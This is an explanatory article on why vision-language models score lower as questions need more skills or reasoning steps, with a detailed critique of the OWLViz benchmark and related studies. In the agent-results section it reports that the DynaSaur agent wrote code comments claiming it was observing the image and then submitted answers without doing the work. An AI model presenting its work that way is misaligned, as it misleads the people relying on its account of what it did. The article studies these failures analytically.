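# Why vision-language models degrade as task difficulty rises: evidence on multi-step visual reasoning and tool use

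## How vision-language models answer questions about images, and how difficulty is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to read documents and charts, answer questions about photographs and, more recently, operate software from screenshots. The main assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are VLMs, as are many models with downloadable weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen-VL series. On several tests, the accuracy of these models falls as questions require more skills or more steps. The models may be weak at single skills such as counting, may fail to combine skills that work well alone, or may make early mistakes that cause errors in later steps. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how a VLM processes an image and what test designers mean when they call one question harder than another.

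### From pixels to an answer

Suppose a user sends a photograph of a street and asks, "What colour is the object to the left of the car?" To answer, the model must recognise the car, work out what is to its left, and name that object's colour. Each step takes a different skill. A skill here means one kind of operation, such as detecting an object, reading text or counting. *Visual Compositional Tuning* (Wu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same question to show how skills combine.

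A typical VLM has three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The software first cuts the photograph into a grid of small square patches; *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives 16 × 16 pixels as an example size. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes information between patches, so the vector for a piece of car door also carries some information about the rest of the car and its surroundings. The projector converts these vectors, known as visual tokens, into the format that the language model uses for words. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the converted vectors join the text vectors in the language model's context. The language model processes both and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of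 a word) at a time.

The language model has to extract "car", "left of" and "green" from the vectors while it composes the answer, because this pipeline never produces a list of objects with their positions and colours. A wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show which of the three went wrong. A minority of models have no separate encoder. Fuyu and EVE, which *From Pixels to Words* (2026) names as early examples, feed image patches directly into the language model.

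The order of image and question can matter too. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Google's Gemma 3, visual tokens can exchange information with one another but cannot use a question that comes after the image. The vectors around the car are therefore the same whether the user asks about a colour or a number plate, and the model has to answer from the information they already contain. Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, advises placing the instruction before the screenshot because this makes clicks more accurate.

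Many VLMs write out some reasoning before they answer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes "non-thinking" and "thinking" variants of Alibaba's model, with the thinking variant getting stronger results on complex reasoning. For the street photograph, a model might write that the car is in the middle, that a litter bin stands to its left, and that the bin is green. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes direct systems, which map an image *v* and a question *q* straight to an answer *y*, from compositional systems, which first go through a sequence of steps *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ. Each step may find an object, read an attribute or settle a relation. An evaluator can inspect written steps, although they may not accurately record the computation behind the answer. Later steps also depend on earlier ones, so if the model mistakes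 a parked van for the car, the answer can be wrong even when the remaining steps contain no errors.

### Where detail gets lost

Many services shrink large images before passing them to the encoder. Anthropic's guide to image input, *Vision*, lists a long-edge limit of 2,576 pixels for Claude 4.7 and later models and 1,568 pixels for the others, with a further cap on visual tokens. Under the lower limits, a photograph of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels shrinks to 1,456 × 819. A letterbox 60 pixels wide in the original then spans about 23 pixels, which is narrower than one of Claude's 28-pixel patches.

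Other systems set very different limits. According to OpenAI's guide to image input, images are divided into 32-pixel patches, and the default setting for GPT-6 Astra does not shrink a photograph of this size. For most image analysis with Gemini, Google's *Media resolution* recommends a setting that allows at most 1,120 tokens per image. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5, a much older open model, pads every picture to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels, which yields 576 tokens. Division then gives the size of the patch of the original photograph that each token represents.

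| System | Visual tokens for a 3,840 × 2,160 photograph | Side of the square each token covers, in original pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576, some of them padding | 160 |
| Gemini, recommended setting | up to 1,120 | about 86, if spread evenly |
| Claude, lower limits | 1,560 | about 74 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 4,784 | about 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default setting | 8,160 | 32 |

This is only a rough guide, since one encoder may capture more detail per token than another. Still, scores from the LLaVA-1.5 period partly reflect a much coarser input than current models receive.

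Compression inside the model can remove more detail. Qwen3-VL's projector merges each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one token, so an image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). Each token then represents 32 × 32 pixels, and a small sign may share a token with the wall behind it. It is less clear how much detail is lost this way. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) calls the same kind of merge "nearly free" because neighbouring patches are highly redundant. That seems right for a car door but doubtful for small print. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) found that the nearest-neighbour rankings of image vectors diverged by 40–60% between the projector's input and output. Losses at individual patches also helped to explain wrong answers about fine detail. The study concerns projectors in general, so it does not show how much detail 2 × 2 merging loses.

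Designers have tried to preserve more visual detail. The first Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 × 448 pixels, and *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL replaced this with an input that varies with the image's size. Qwen3-VL also adds vectors from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, which preserves more low-level visual information. These changes cannot restore detail that is already missing from the image file, and Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text difficult to read. In the street question, lost detail matters much more if the object is a thin post in the distance than if it is a nearby bin.

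### What tools and screen control add

A tool-calling agent is a model that can call external programs, such as a cropper, an object detector, a code interpreter or a web search, and use their output. The software around the model, called the harness, runs each program and returns the result. Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, describes how Google's model works in a repeated cycle of "Think, Act, Observe". Given the street photograph, the model might plan to enlarge the area to the left of the car and write a few lines of Python to crop it. The harness runs the code and adds the crop to the model's context as a new image. The model then names the colour or crops again.

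If the harness cuts the crop from the original file, the letterbox goes from 23 pixels back to its original 60, and enlarging the crop can spread it over several patches. Cropping cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded. It also depends on the skill it is meant to assist, because the model must roughly locate the car before choosing where to crop.

A GUI agent operates a graphical user interface by clicking, scrolling and typing. Suppose the street photograph is the third in a gallery on a property website. In the loop that Anthropic describes, the model requests a screenshot and the harness returns one. The model replies with a click at the pixel coordinates of the third thumbnail. The harness performs the click and returns a new screenshot, and the model may then zoom in on the area beside the car. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting another action.

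Every click in this loop requires grounding, which means linking words to the right place in an image. Here, the model must link "third photograph" to a spot on the screen. It may not detect a missed click. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result, and suggests prompting the model to take and assess a screenshot after each step.

### What makes a question hard

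Skill count, which Wu and colleagues call the *k*-value, is the number of different skills that annotators judge a question to need, and it depends on the list of skills they start from. Wu and colleagues use ten skills, all visual, and leave out mathematics and cultural knowledge. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on their test, *OWLViz*, fell as questions needed more skills. They start from eighteen skills, including arithmetic, web search and the use of a graphical interface, and let annotators add others. *OWLViz* counts four skills in the question "How many umbrellas have 3 or more colors?", while the ten-skill list would give three, because only *OWLViz* separates recognising an object from detecting where it is.

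A hop is one step in a question where the model must find one fact before it can look for the next. In *HopChain*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated long chains of hops for training. One starts from a poster about book censorship. The model must count the letters after the slash in a web address (6), find the slice of a ring chart marked 6%, note its colour (red), and check that a book cover elsewhere has the same colour. It must then find the red building icon, read its percentage (16), and add a figure from another panel (18) to get 34. Finally, it must find the slice closest to that total (32%) and subtract the original 6 to get 26. A second counting step would add a hop without raising the skill count.

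The number of objects measures how many things a model must keep apart. For agents, researchers can also count actions, but the total depends on the harness. OpenAI's guide to computer use recommends that GPT-6 Astra write scripts, and a single call can contain many clicks or a loop, so ten calls may do far more than ten single clicks. The time a person needs is closest to the everyday sense of difficulty, though it varies from person to person. Nguyen and colleagues put it at under a minute for their questions, which is too coarse to rank those questions by difficulty.

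These measures can give conflicting results even for a single picture. Suppose sixty birds sit on a wire above the car, and a second user asks, "How many birds are there?" The actions and times below are estimates.

| Measure | Colour of the object left of the car | Number of birds |
|---|---|---|
| Skill count | 3 | 2 |
| Hops | 3 | 1 |
| Objects to keep apart | 2 | 60 |
| Actions, with a cropping tool | 0 or 1 | perhaps 5 |
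| Time for a person | a second or two | up to a minute |

The colour question is harder by skill count and number of hops, but the bird question is harder by every other measure. If a test sorts its questions by skill count and the higher levels also happen to have more crowded pictures, accuracy will fall from level to level even if combining skills does not itself lower it.

Some designers use a model's answers to determine which questions are hard. Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question from a weaker model and discarded every question it got right all eight times. This removes trivial questions, but it defines difficulty by one model's weaknesses, so models with similar weaknesses will score lower on the remaining questions.

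### How tests score answers

Exact match accepts only an answer identical to a reference answer, apart from trivial formatting. If the reference is "green", then "Green" passes but "The bin is green" fails, although it names the right colour. Test designers reduce this problem by telling the model which format to use and by listing accepted variants. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, accept three forms of one street's name. They also report scores from a judge model, GPT-4o, which assesses whether an answer means the same as the reference. A judge model would accept "The bin is green", but it might also accept "turquoise", and that error would go unnoticed unless someone checked. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) therefore recommends using a judge of a different class from the model under test and rigorously comparing its verdicts with human ones on both easy and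 hard items.

Answer formats also set the chance level, the accuracy that guessing alone would give. It is 50% for yes-or-no questions and 25% for four equally likely options. If a model can answer a share *p* of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest with chance level *c*, its expected accuracy is *a* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*, so *p* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). A score of 60% corresponds to answering about 47% of four-option questions without guessing, but only 20% of yes-or-no questions. Open questions also have a chance level above zero, since a model can guess that a letterbox is red from the word "letterbox" alone. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their short, constrained formats may make correct answers more likely, and they saw markedly more failures when they tried open-ended formats.

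VLMs usually pick their words with some randomness, so a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. When Wang and colleagues asked two Qwen3.5 models each of their generated questions several times, more than half of the questions drew both right and wrong answers. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt, and averaging over repeated runs makes the estimate steadier. It is stricter than counting a success in any of several attempts. A model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly has a pass@1 of 50% on that question, but a 94% chance of at least one success in four independent attempts.

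### What a human baseline establishes

A human baseline shows that people can answer the questions and how well a particular group did under particular conditions. It does not give the maximum or average performance of people in general. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* asks researchers to state the reference population. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities in AI, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, and any important differences between the human test and the model's. These requirements apply equally well to questions about images.

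Human scores need the same scrutiny. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018), an early test built on questions from blind people, collected ten answers to each question and computed human accuracy by comparing one set of answers with the other nine, so its score measures agreement. If nine people call the bin green and the tenth calls it teal, the tenth answer lowers the human score, although nobody misread the picture. Test conditions can also bias a comparison in either direction. A participant with a web browser has an advantage over a model without one, while a participant who has to hurry may miscount birds they would count correctly with more time.

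## OWLViz, a test where accuracy fell as questions needed more skills

Nguyen and colleagues built OWLViz to test whether VLMs and agents can answer short, practical questions about photographs when the answer takes several skills. They presented it in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, and reported that two VLMs were less accurate on the hardest level of questions than on the easiest. The best model also scored far below a group of college students. The drop in accuracy is fairly clear for one of the two models, but given the test's design, several things other than the number of skills could explain it.

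### How the authors built the test

OWLViz has 248 questions, each about one image. Some images are dark, blurred or low in contrast. Others show crowded scenes in which the model has to count or measure. A third kind contains only a small clue, such as a logo or part of a sign, and the model has to find the rest of the answer on the web. About half of the images come from a handful of property and stock-photo websites or are the authors' own screenshots.

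The eighteen skills on the annotators' starting list fall into three groups.

| Group | Skills |
|---|---|
| Visual | recognising people, recognising objects, detecting objects, segmenting objects, finding an object's two endpoints, judging spatial relations, identifying attributes |
| Reasoning | counting, comparing, arithmetic, measuring objects, logical operations |
| Tools | reading text (optical character recognition, or OCR), scanning QR codes, using a graphical interface, searching for outside knowledge, retrieving information from image metadata, calling an external program |

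The final tally also contains six skills that annotators added, including Google Lens and web browsing. Several entries overlap. Recognising, detecting and segmenting objects all involve working out what is in the picture and where, so one annotator might list one skill for finding an umbrella while another lists three.

Nguyen and colleagues wrote and annotated all the questions themselves. One author collected the images and drafted the questions, and five others reviewed the wording. A program then randomly assigned each question to at least two reviewers, who saw only the image and the text. The team discarded any question that the reviewers could not reliably answer without help from its author, so the remaining questions probably have definite answers. This process is a weaker check on the skill labels, because the team does not report how often two annotators agreed on a question's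 skills.

Those labels largely determine the three difficulty levels. The idea of three levels comes from GAIA, a 2023 test of general AI assistants, but OWLViz counts different skills, while GAIA's levels depend on the length of the task. In the 103 text-only GAIA tasks that *ReThinker* (2026) describes, people need fewer than five steps at level 1, five to ten at level 2 and more than ten at level 3, and they need tools more at higher levels.

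Level 1 questions typically need at most two skills and at most one external tool. In one example, the question is how many people are visible to the left of a white line across a night scene. The answer is 2. The annotators listed two skills for this question: recognising people and calling an external program, for instance to enhance the image.

Level 2 questions generally need three to five skills and combine two tools. The umbrella question from the previous section is one example. The model has to recognise the umbrellas, locate each one, identify its colours and count the umbrellas with three or more colours. The answer is again 2.

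Level 3 questions are open-ended and may involve any number of actions, any tools and full access to the internet. In one example, the user says a photograph comes from Fairfax, Virginia, and asks for the name of the road. The answer is Shadowridge Drive. The annotators listed six skills for this question: reading text, searching for knowledge, retrieving it, using a graphical interface, comparing, and judging spatial relations. A person would probably read any visible text, search for it on a map and compare the map with the photograph.

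A question's difficulty level depends on which skills its annotators listed. The night-scene question asks how many people are on one side of a line, but its annotators listed neither counting nor spatial relations. Adding both would bring its total to four skills and place it at level 2, with the umbrella question.

Across the whole test, annotators listed object detection most often, followed by OCR and spatial relations. Counting was the most common of the five reasoning skills. A skill could appear in most questions and still cause few of the errors, so these totals don't measure how often models fail at each skill. OWLViz doesn't identify the weak skills, because it neither compares accuracy on questions with and without each skill nor tests each skill separately.

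### Accuracy at each level

Nguyen and colleagues tested 27 VLMs and split the results by level for two of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.2-90B, a large model with downloadable weights. The question counts in this table are estimates from the published percentages.

| Level | Questions (estimated) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.2-90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 to 43 | 33% | 23% |
| 2 | about 190 to 200 | 21% | 21% |
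| 3 | about 20 | 5% | 10% |

These must be exact match scores, because Llama's judge-scored accuracy on the whole test, 24.70%, is higher than its score at any single level.

The estimates assume that the models were scored on 251 questions rather than 248. Gemini's overall exact match score of 21.51% equals 54 correct answers out of 251. Out of 248, 53 correct answers would give 21.37% and 54 would give 21.77%. Every exact match score for the plain VLMs also fits 251, as does every judge-scored one except GPT-4V's. The team may have removed three questions after scoring the models. The difference barely affects the overall scores, but using 251 makes it possible to estimate the size of each level. A division into 30, 201 and 20 questions at levels 1, 2 and 3 reproduces all six level scores and both totals for Gemini and Llama. Gemini would have 10 + 43 + 1 = 54 correct answers and Llama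 7 + 43 + 2 = 52. Other divisions also fit, with up to 43 questions at level 1, but they all leave about 20 at level 3.

With so few questions, chance strongly affects the scores. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Gemini scored 5% on the 20 questions at level 3, so its standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/20), or about 4.9 percentage points. Gemini probably got one question right, and a second correct answer would have tied it with Llama.

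Gemini's fall from 33% to 5% is still larger than chance would usually produce. If levels 1 and 3 were equally hard for it, a fall at least this large would have a probability of about 2%, based on an exact test on 10 correct answers out of 30 and 1 out of 20. The evidence of a decline is much weaker for Llama. Its score fell 13 points between the same levels, with a standard error of about 10 points on the difference. Between levels 1 and 2, which contain most of the questions, Llama lost only 2 points, while Gemini lost 12 with a standard error of about 9.

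### Other explanations for the fall

The models in this part of the study had no tools, which matters most at level 3, where questions may require a web search. Without one, a model can name the road in Fairfax only if it remembers the place or guesses well, so its failure doesn't show that it can read text and judge spatial relations separately but not together. Level 2 questions also tend to need more tools than level 1 questions, so they have the same problem. A cleaner comparison would hold the need for tools and web access constant and vary only the number of skills.

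The form of the answers could also affect accuracy. OWLViz mixes yes-or-no questions, multiple choice, numbers and short phrases, and some of these are much easier to guess than others. Nguyen and colleagues included the judge model's instructions in the July 2025 version of their study, and one example there, about parking spaces, has just two options, "at least 24" and "no more than 20". A model that guessed would get half of such questions right, but it would almost never guess a phrase like "Shadowridge Drive". If level 1 has more two-option questions than level 3, accuracy will fall between those levels even for a model that only guesses. Nguyen and colleagues do not give the mix of formats at each level.

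OWLViz's choice of questions also makes its scores hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues describe the set as questions that large proprietary VLMs failed to answer, but they don't name those models. Suppose that such a model ordinarily answers 90% of two-skill questions and 50% of four-skill questions. If the test keeps only the questions that model failed, scores at both levels depend on how often it fails the same question again and how far other models share its weaknesses. This selection could hide a real effect of skill count or exaggerate it, so Llama's nearly equal scores at levels 1 and 2 don't show that additional skills are harmless in everyday questions.

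OWLViz also reports only an overall human score, so we can't tell whether the students' accuracy fell at higher levels too. If it fell as steeply as Gemini's, the higher levels might simply contain harder questions, with smaller details or more obscure places. If it stayed flat, the case for a weakness specific to models would be much stronger.

### Students and models without tools

The students answered 69.2% of the questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, reached 21.51% by exact match and 27.09% with GPT-4o as the judge. The paper's summary compares the human score with the 27.09%, a gap of about 42 points. The results table lists the human score under exact match, where the gap is about 48 points.

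Both gaps are large, partly because of how the questions were selected. OWLViz kept questions that models had failed and removed questions that human reviewers could not answer, and both choices favour people. A random sample of everyday questions would probably give a smaller gap.

The human score is hard to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues do not say how many students took part or whether they could use a browser, which would matter a great deal for the question about the road in Fairfax. The score, 69.21%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of either 248 or 251, so it may be an average over several people. Models could also exceed it, although the project's website describes it as an upper bound for them, because the students missed almost a third of the questions and reviewers had managed to answer those.

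Some models scored much lower by exact match, which is strict, than with the judge. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 2.79% by exact match and 25.90% with the judge, close to Gemini's 27.09%. Much of the apparent failure to understand the picture came from not following the answer format.

LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model with very coarse image input, received a judge score of 19.92%, the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and slightly above GPT-4o's 19.52%. The three models are unlikely to be equally good at seeing. Lucky guesses would raise all three scores by similar amounts, and the stronger models would lose their usual lead if OWLViz had used them, or close relatives, to select its questions. Either way, OWLViz is a poor guide to differences between these models. The same caution applies to model size. Llama 3.2 scored 25.10% with 11 billion parameters and 24.70% with 90 billion, but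 choosing questions that strong models fail could hide an advantage of scale.

### What agents gained over their own base model

Nguyen and colleagues also tested agents and reported in their summary that these did even worse than the best VLM, Gemini. But the agents mostly ran on GPT-4o, so estimating what tools contributed requires comparing them with GPT-4o alone. All scores in this table come from the same study, and every system except Gemini uses the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

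| System | Exact match | Judge-scored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without tools | 16.33% | 19.52% |
| HF Agent | 18.32% | 24.08% |
| DynaSaur | 16.23% | 26.67% |
| HYDRA | 10.75% | 12.35% |
| ViperGPT | 7.56% | 12.35% |
| LLaVA-Plus | 0.00% | 2.50% |
| UI-TARS (GUI agent) | 0.00% | 12.31% |
| ShowUI (GUI agent) | 0.00% | 12.80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools | 21.51% | 27.09% |

Two tool-calling agents scored higher than plain GPT-4o when the judge graded the answers. HF Agent has a fixed set of tools for examining images and browsing the web. DynaSaur, which two OWLViz authors helped develop, can write new tools in Python and save them for later use. The judge's grades put DynaSaur about seven points above GPT-4o and close to Gemini, but it showed no gain over GPT-4o by exact match.

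The other three tool-calling agents on GPT-4o did worse than the model alone. ViperGPT, for example, has GPT-4o write a program that calls several specialised vision models, and it answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o did when given the image directly. A sixth agent, GPT4Tools, runs on Vicuna, a small language model that LLaVA-1.5-7B also uses. It scored 14.34% with the judge, against LLaVA's 19.92%. Access to tools therefore did not by itself raise accuracy, and results depended heavily on how an agent used them.

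Even DynaSaur's gain is uncertain. Three of the four percentages for HF Agent and DynaSaur match a whole number of correct answers out of 191 questions but not out of 251, so these two agents may have answered a smaller set. If so, DynaSaur's seven-point advantage over GPT-4o has a standard error of about four points. It is also unclear why 60 questions would be missing. If they were excluded because the agents crashed on them, counting them as wrong would lower DynaSaur's judge score to about 20% and HF Agent's to about 18%, and the advantage over GPT-4o would nearly disappear. If the missing questions were a random sample, the published comparison is still valid.

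OWLViz reports that agents often ignored their tools. DynaSaur tended to write comments in its code, such as one saying it was observing the image, and then submit an answer without running anything useful. To address this, the paper compared DynaSaur's results on 100 questions with and without an instruction to check each answer using at least one external tool. Exact match accuracy rose from 9% to 11% with the instruction, a net gain of two questions, which chance could easily explain.

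Tool use rose much more than accuracy did. Mentions of pytesseract, a program for reading text, rose from 34 to 262, and mentions of the object detector YOLO rose from 1 to 120. A transcript that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025 shows how tool use could rise so much without improving accuracy more. The question asks how many books in a shop window have their full front covers visible, and the answer is 38. Without the instruction, DynaSaur looked at the picture and answered 23. With it, the agent first tried to read text, which was of little use for counting, and then failed to run YOLO because of errors in its own code. It then wrote a program that counted large outlines in the image and found 72. It judged this too high, kept only outlines of a certain shape, and submitted the resulting 13 as the more accurate count. The instruction led the agent to run tools, but it still lacked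 a working detector and a sound way to check the result.

The GUI agents, UI-TARS and ShowUI, barely used the screen. Each relied on GPT-4o for reasoning and a small model to choose actions. UI-TARS averaged 0.91 clicks per task and ShowUI 0.97. Including hovering and scrolling, UI-TARS made about two actions per task and ShowUI just over one, which would be too few for most web searches to succeed. Neither agent got an exact match, but the judge accepted about 12% of UI-TARS's answers and 13% of ShowUI's, so the exact-match scores of zero partly reflect the answer format. The judge scores are still well below GPT-4o's 19.52%, so this way of operating a screen probably lowered accuracy.

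### One question with several wrong answers

One OWLViz question is about an aerial photograph of a city block, with a plot of land outlined in yellow and marked "For Sale". The model has to name the shop across the street, and either "Wheat Bay" or "Uniquely Chengdu" counts as correct. It has to find the plot, work out which street the plot faces, find the building opposite and match that building to a business name. It may need a map for the last step.

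In the transcripts from Nguyen and colleagues, Gemini found the plot and identified it as facing Alder Street. It described the building opposite as having several tenants and answered that the shop was "Not identifiable". Alder Street may have been the wrong street, since the plot's address is on East 13th Avenue. Even with the right street, Gemini had no search tool for finding the shop's name. Molmo, an open model, gave a street name, "Kincaid Street", instead of a shop.

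HF Agent queried its image tool once, for the name on the building across the street. It submitted the tool's answer, "Stoneworks Massage & Skin Care", without using its web browser to check it.

The transcripts for this example show two separate DynaSaur runs, which Nguyen and colleagues combine in their account. They write that the agent used OCR and a web search to find the plot's address and then settled on "Starbucks Coffee". That answer came from the run without the instruction to use a tool, in which DynaSaur looked at the image but never searched, so the answer was unsupported. In the run with the instruction, OCR repeatedly found no text. The agent then sensibly searched for businesses near 821–825 East 13th Avenue in Eugene, Oregon, an address that appears in the image's file name, but it picked the wrong one, a café called Espresso Roma, and set out to confirm it.

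The file name also complicates the comparison. It gave the agents an address that a model shown only the pixels would not have, so any success on this question could have come from the file name. ShowUI, which had only two actions available, tried to scroll and gave no answer.

Gemini lacked a search tool and may have chosen the wrong street, HF Agent relied on a wrong reading, and DynaSaur once skipped the search and once searched without finding the shop. Neither the overall scores nor the annotators' list of required skills distinguishes these failures.

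### Old models and a private test

The scores are older than the conference paper. Nguyen and colleagues had already reported the best result, 27.09%, in an abstract for a 2025 workshop. They tested a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) was testing newer models, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra, on scientific images with code execution and image inspection tools.

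The OWLViz website lists no scores for models of that generation. Nguyen and colleagues keep the questions private so that they do not end up in training data, but this makes the experiment harder for others to repeat. Researchers who want to test a newer model or split the human scores by level have to ask the team for access.

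## Why needing more skills lowers accuracy, and when it does not

OWLViz could not separate the effect of the number of skills from the effects of everything else that changed between its levels. Still, accuracy should fall somewhat as questions require more skills, even for a model that combines them perfectly, because if each skill sometimes fails, each added skill is another chance to fail. The failure rates of the individual skills give a rough estimate of how large this fall should be. A much larger fall suggests that the model has trouble combining skills.

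### The product of the skill accuracies

Suppose a question needs *k* skills, the model applies skill *i* correctly with probability *p*ᵢ, and a single failure makes the answer wrong. If the failures are independent, so that one skill failing makes another neither more nor less likely to fail, the accuracy is

*a* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ.

If the model applies each of the three skills in the street question correctly 95% of the time, and errors on the skills are independent, it would answer about 86% of such questions correctly. The table gives the accuracy for other cases and the range possible if errors are not independent.

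| Accuracy of each skill | Skills needed | If failures are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 5 | 77% | 75% | 95% |
| 95% | 8 | 66% | 60% | 95% |
| 80% | 2 | 64% | 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 5 | 33% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% | 8 | 17% | 0% | 80% |

Skills often fail together. If one photograph in five is too dark for the model to make out anything, and the model makes no mistakes on the others, every skill has an accuracy of 80% and so does any combination of them. At the other extreme, failures never coincide. Five skills might each fail on a different fifth of the photographs, and then every photograph defeats one of them and the model answers nothing correctly. In general,

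max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) ≤ *a* ≤ min *p*ᵢ.

Accuracy cannot exceed that of the weakest skill, and it cannot fall below 100% minus the sum of the failure rates.

A score below this range means something other than the listed skills went wrong. The cause may be a composition gap, which is the accuracy lost on a combined question when the model answers each of its parts correctly. Or the question may need an unlisted skill, such as comparing two numbers. These two causes can be hard to tell apart, since deciding what to look at next could count as either. A score above the range usually means the model guessed well or did not need all the listed skills. Scores inside the range are less informative, especially when the skills are weak and the range runs from 0% to 80%.

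Guessing hides part of the drop in accuracy that comes from needing more skills. For example, a model might have 80% accuracy on each skill and guess whenever a skill fails. When the number of skills needed rises from two to eight, its score drops from 64% to 17% on open questions, from 73% to 38% on questions with four options, and from 82% to 58% on yes-or-no questions. Without guessing, the drop would be the same in all three formats, but the yes-or-no score falls only about half as far as the open-question score.

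Models' accuracy on a single skill can be well below 95%, even for simple tasks. *Decomposing Complex Visual Comprehension into Atomic Visual Skills for Vision Language Models* (Chae, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 basic skills for reading school geometry diagrams, such as judging whether two lines are parallel. The paper calls these skills "atomic" because splitting them further would be impossible or unnatural. Over 13,188 questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 72%, OpenAI's o3 65% and GPT-4o 55%. The researchers answered 99% of a sample of the computer-generated questions correctly. If failures were independent, a model with 72% accuracy on each skill would correctly answer 52% of questions that need two skills and 19% of questions that need five.

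Scores for individual skills varied widely around this average, though. Most models did well at reading text and recognising shapes and badly at angles, parallel lines and tangents, so which skills a question needs may matter more than how many. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that no question can isolate a skill completely. A question about angle ABC requires the model to read three letters, so the score for angles already includes some failures to read. Multiplying it by the score for reading text counts those failures twice and makes the prediction too low.

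### Facts that models know separately but fail to combine

One way to remove single-skill failures from the comparison is to build the combined questions only from parts that the models get right. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* with nine omni-modal models, which take sound and video as well as images and text. The models first answered about 4,000 questions, each about a single fact in a video, and got 94.7% right on average. The team then combined only the facts that all nine models had answered correctly into about 5,000 new questions, half with two hops and half with three. It removed questions that were ambiguous or that a model could answer from one clue or from common sense.

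Every question had four options. The models received the same video under the same settings as before, but each question came in a separate call, so they had no access to their earlier answers.

| Model | Single facts | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 94.7% | 64.1% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 98.5% | 75.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 93.8% | 60.0% | 58.0% |
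| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 90.9% | 37.4% | 30.0% |

The 94.7% accuracy covers all the single facts, including those that some models got wrong. Accuracy on the facts used in the combined questions is 100%, so both ends of the predicted range are also 100%. The average score on two-hop questions is 64.1%, about 36 points lower. Without lucky guesses the loss would be larger, because a model that solved about 52% of these four-option questions and guessed on the rest would score about 64.1%.

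This is strong evidence of a composition gap or an unlisted skill, such as applying the rule that a question states. But the model may also misread a fact that it read correctly when asked directly, because the combined question requires it to work out which facts it needs and find them again in the video. If this were the whole explanation, and every fact had the same, independent chance of being read correctly again, a chance of 72% would reproduce the two-hop score. It would give only 53% on three-hop questions, where the models scored 62.3%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from having to combine facts at all, with a third fact adding little, unless the three-hop questions are easier in some other way.

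Cheng and colleagues found further signs that combining facts is partly separate from perceiving them. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on text alone, using multiple-choice questions about written scripts. Its average over nine audio-visual reasoning scores rose from 39.8 to 49.4, while its perception got worse. Better perception can hardly explain the gain, although practice with multiple-choice questions may account for some of it. With the smaller 3B model, they looked for a slight change to the weights that would reduce errors on questions combining several facts without affecting performance on single facts. This change produced 82% of the improvement that an unrestricted change of the same size did.

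All the combined questions require connecting something heard to something seen, often at different moments in a video. A question about one photograph involves neither sound nor multiple moments, so the size of this gap may not carry over to VLMs, even if the same kind of loss does.

### Supplying the missing facts

Another approach is to give the model the facts in writing and check whether questions with more steps are still harder. *M3-VQA* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 13,125 questions that need both a picture and outside knowledge. To answer one of them, the model has to identify a stadium in a picture, find out which sport people play there, and then find the country that sport comes from. In one condition, the researchers gave the model the exact Wikipedia sentences that support each step.

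Accuracy still fell with every additional hop, and with every additional entity (a particular person, animal, brand or place) in the question. InternVL2.5-78B, an open model, scored highest with these sentences, at 58.7%. Missing knowledge therefore cannot explain the whole fall. Little of the remaining difficulty seems to be visual, because Llama-3.1-8B, a language model given only a description of each picture, scored 42.3% with the same sentences, not far below the 49.9% average for all seven models in this condition.

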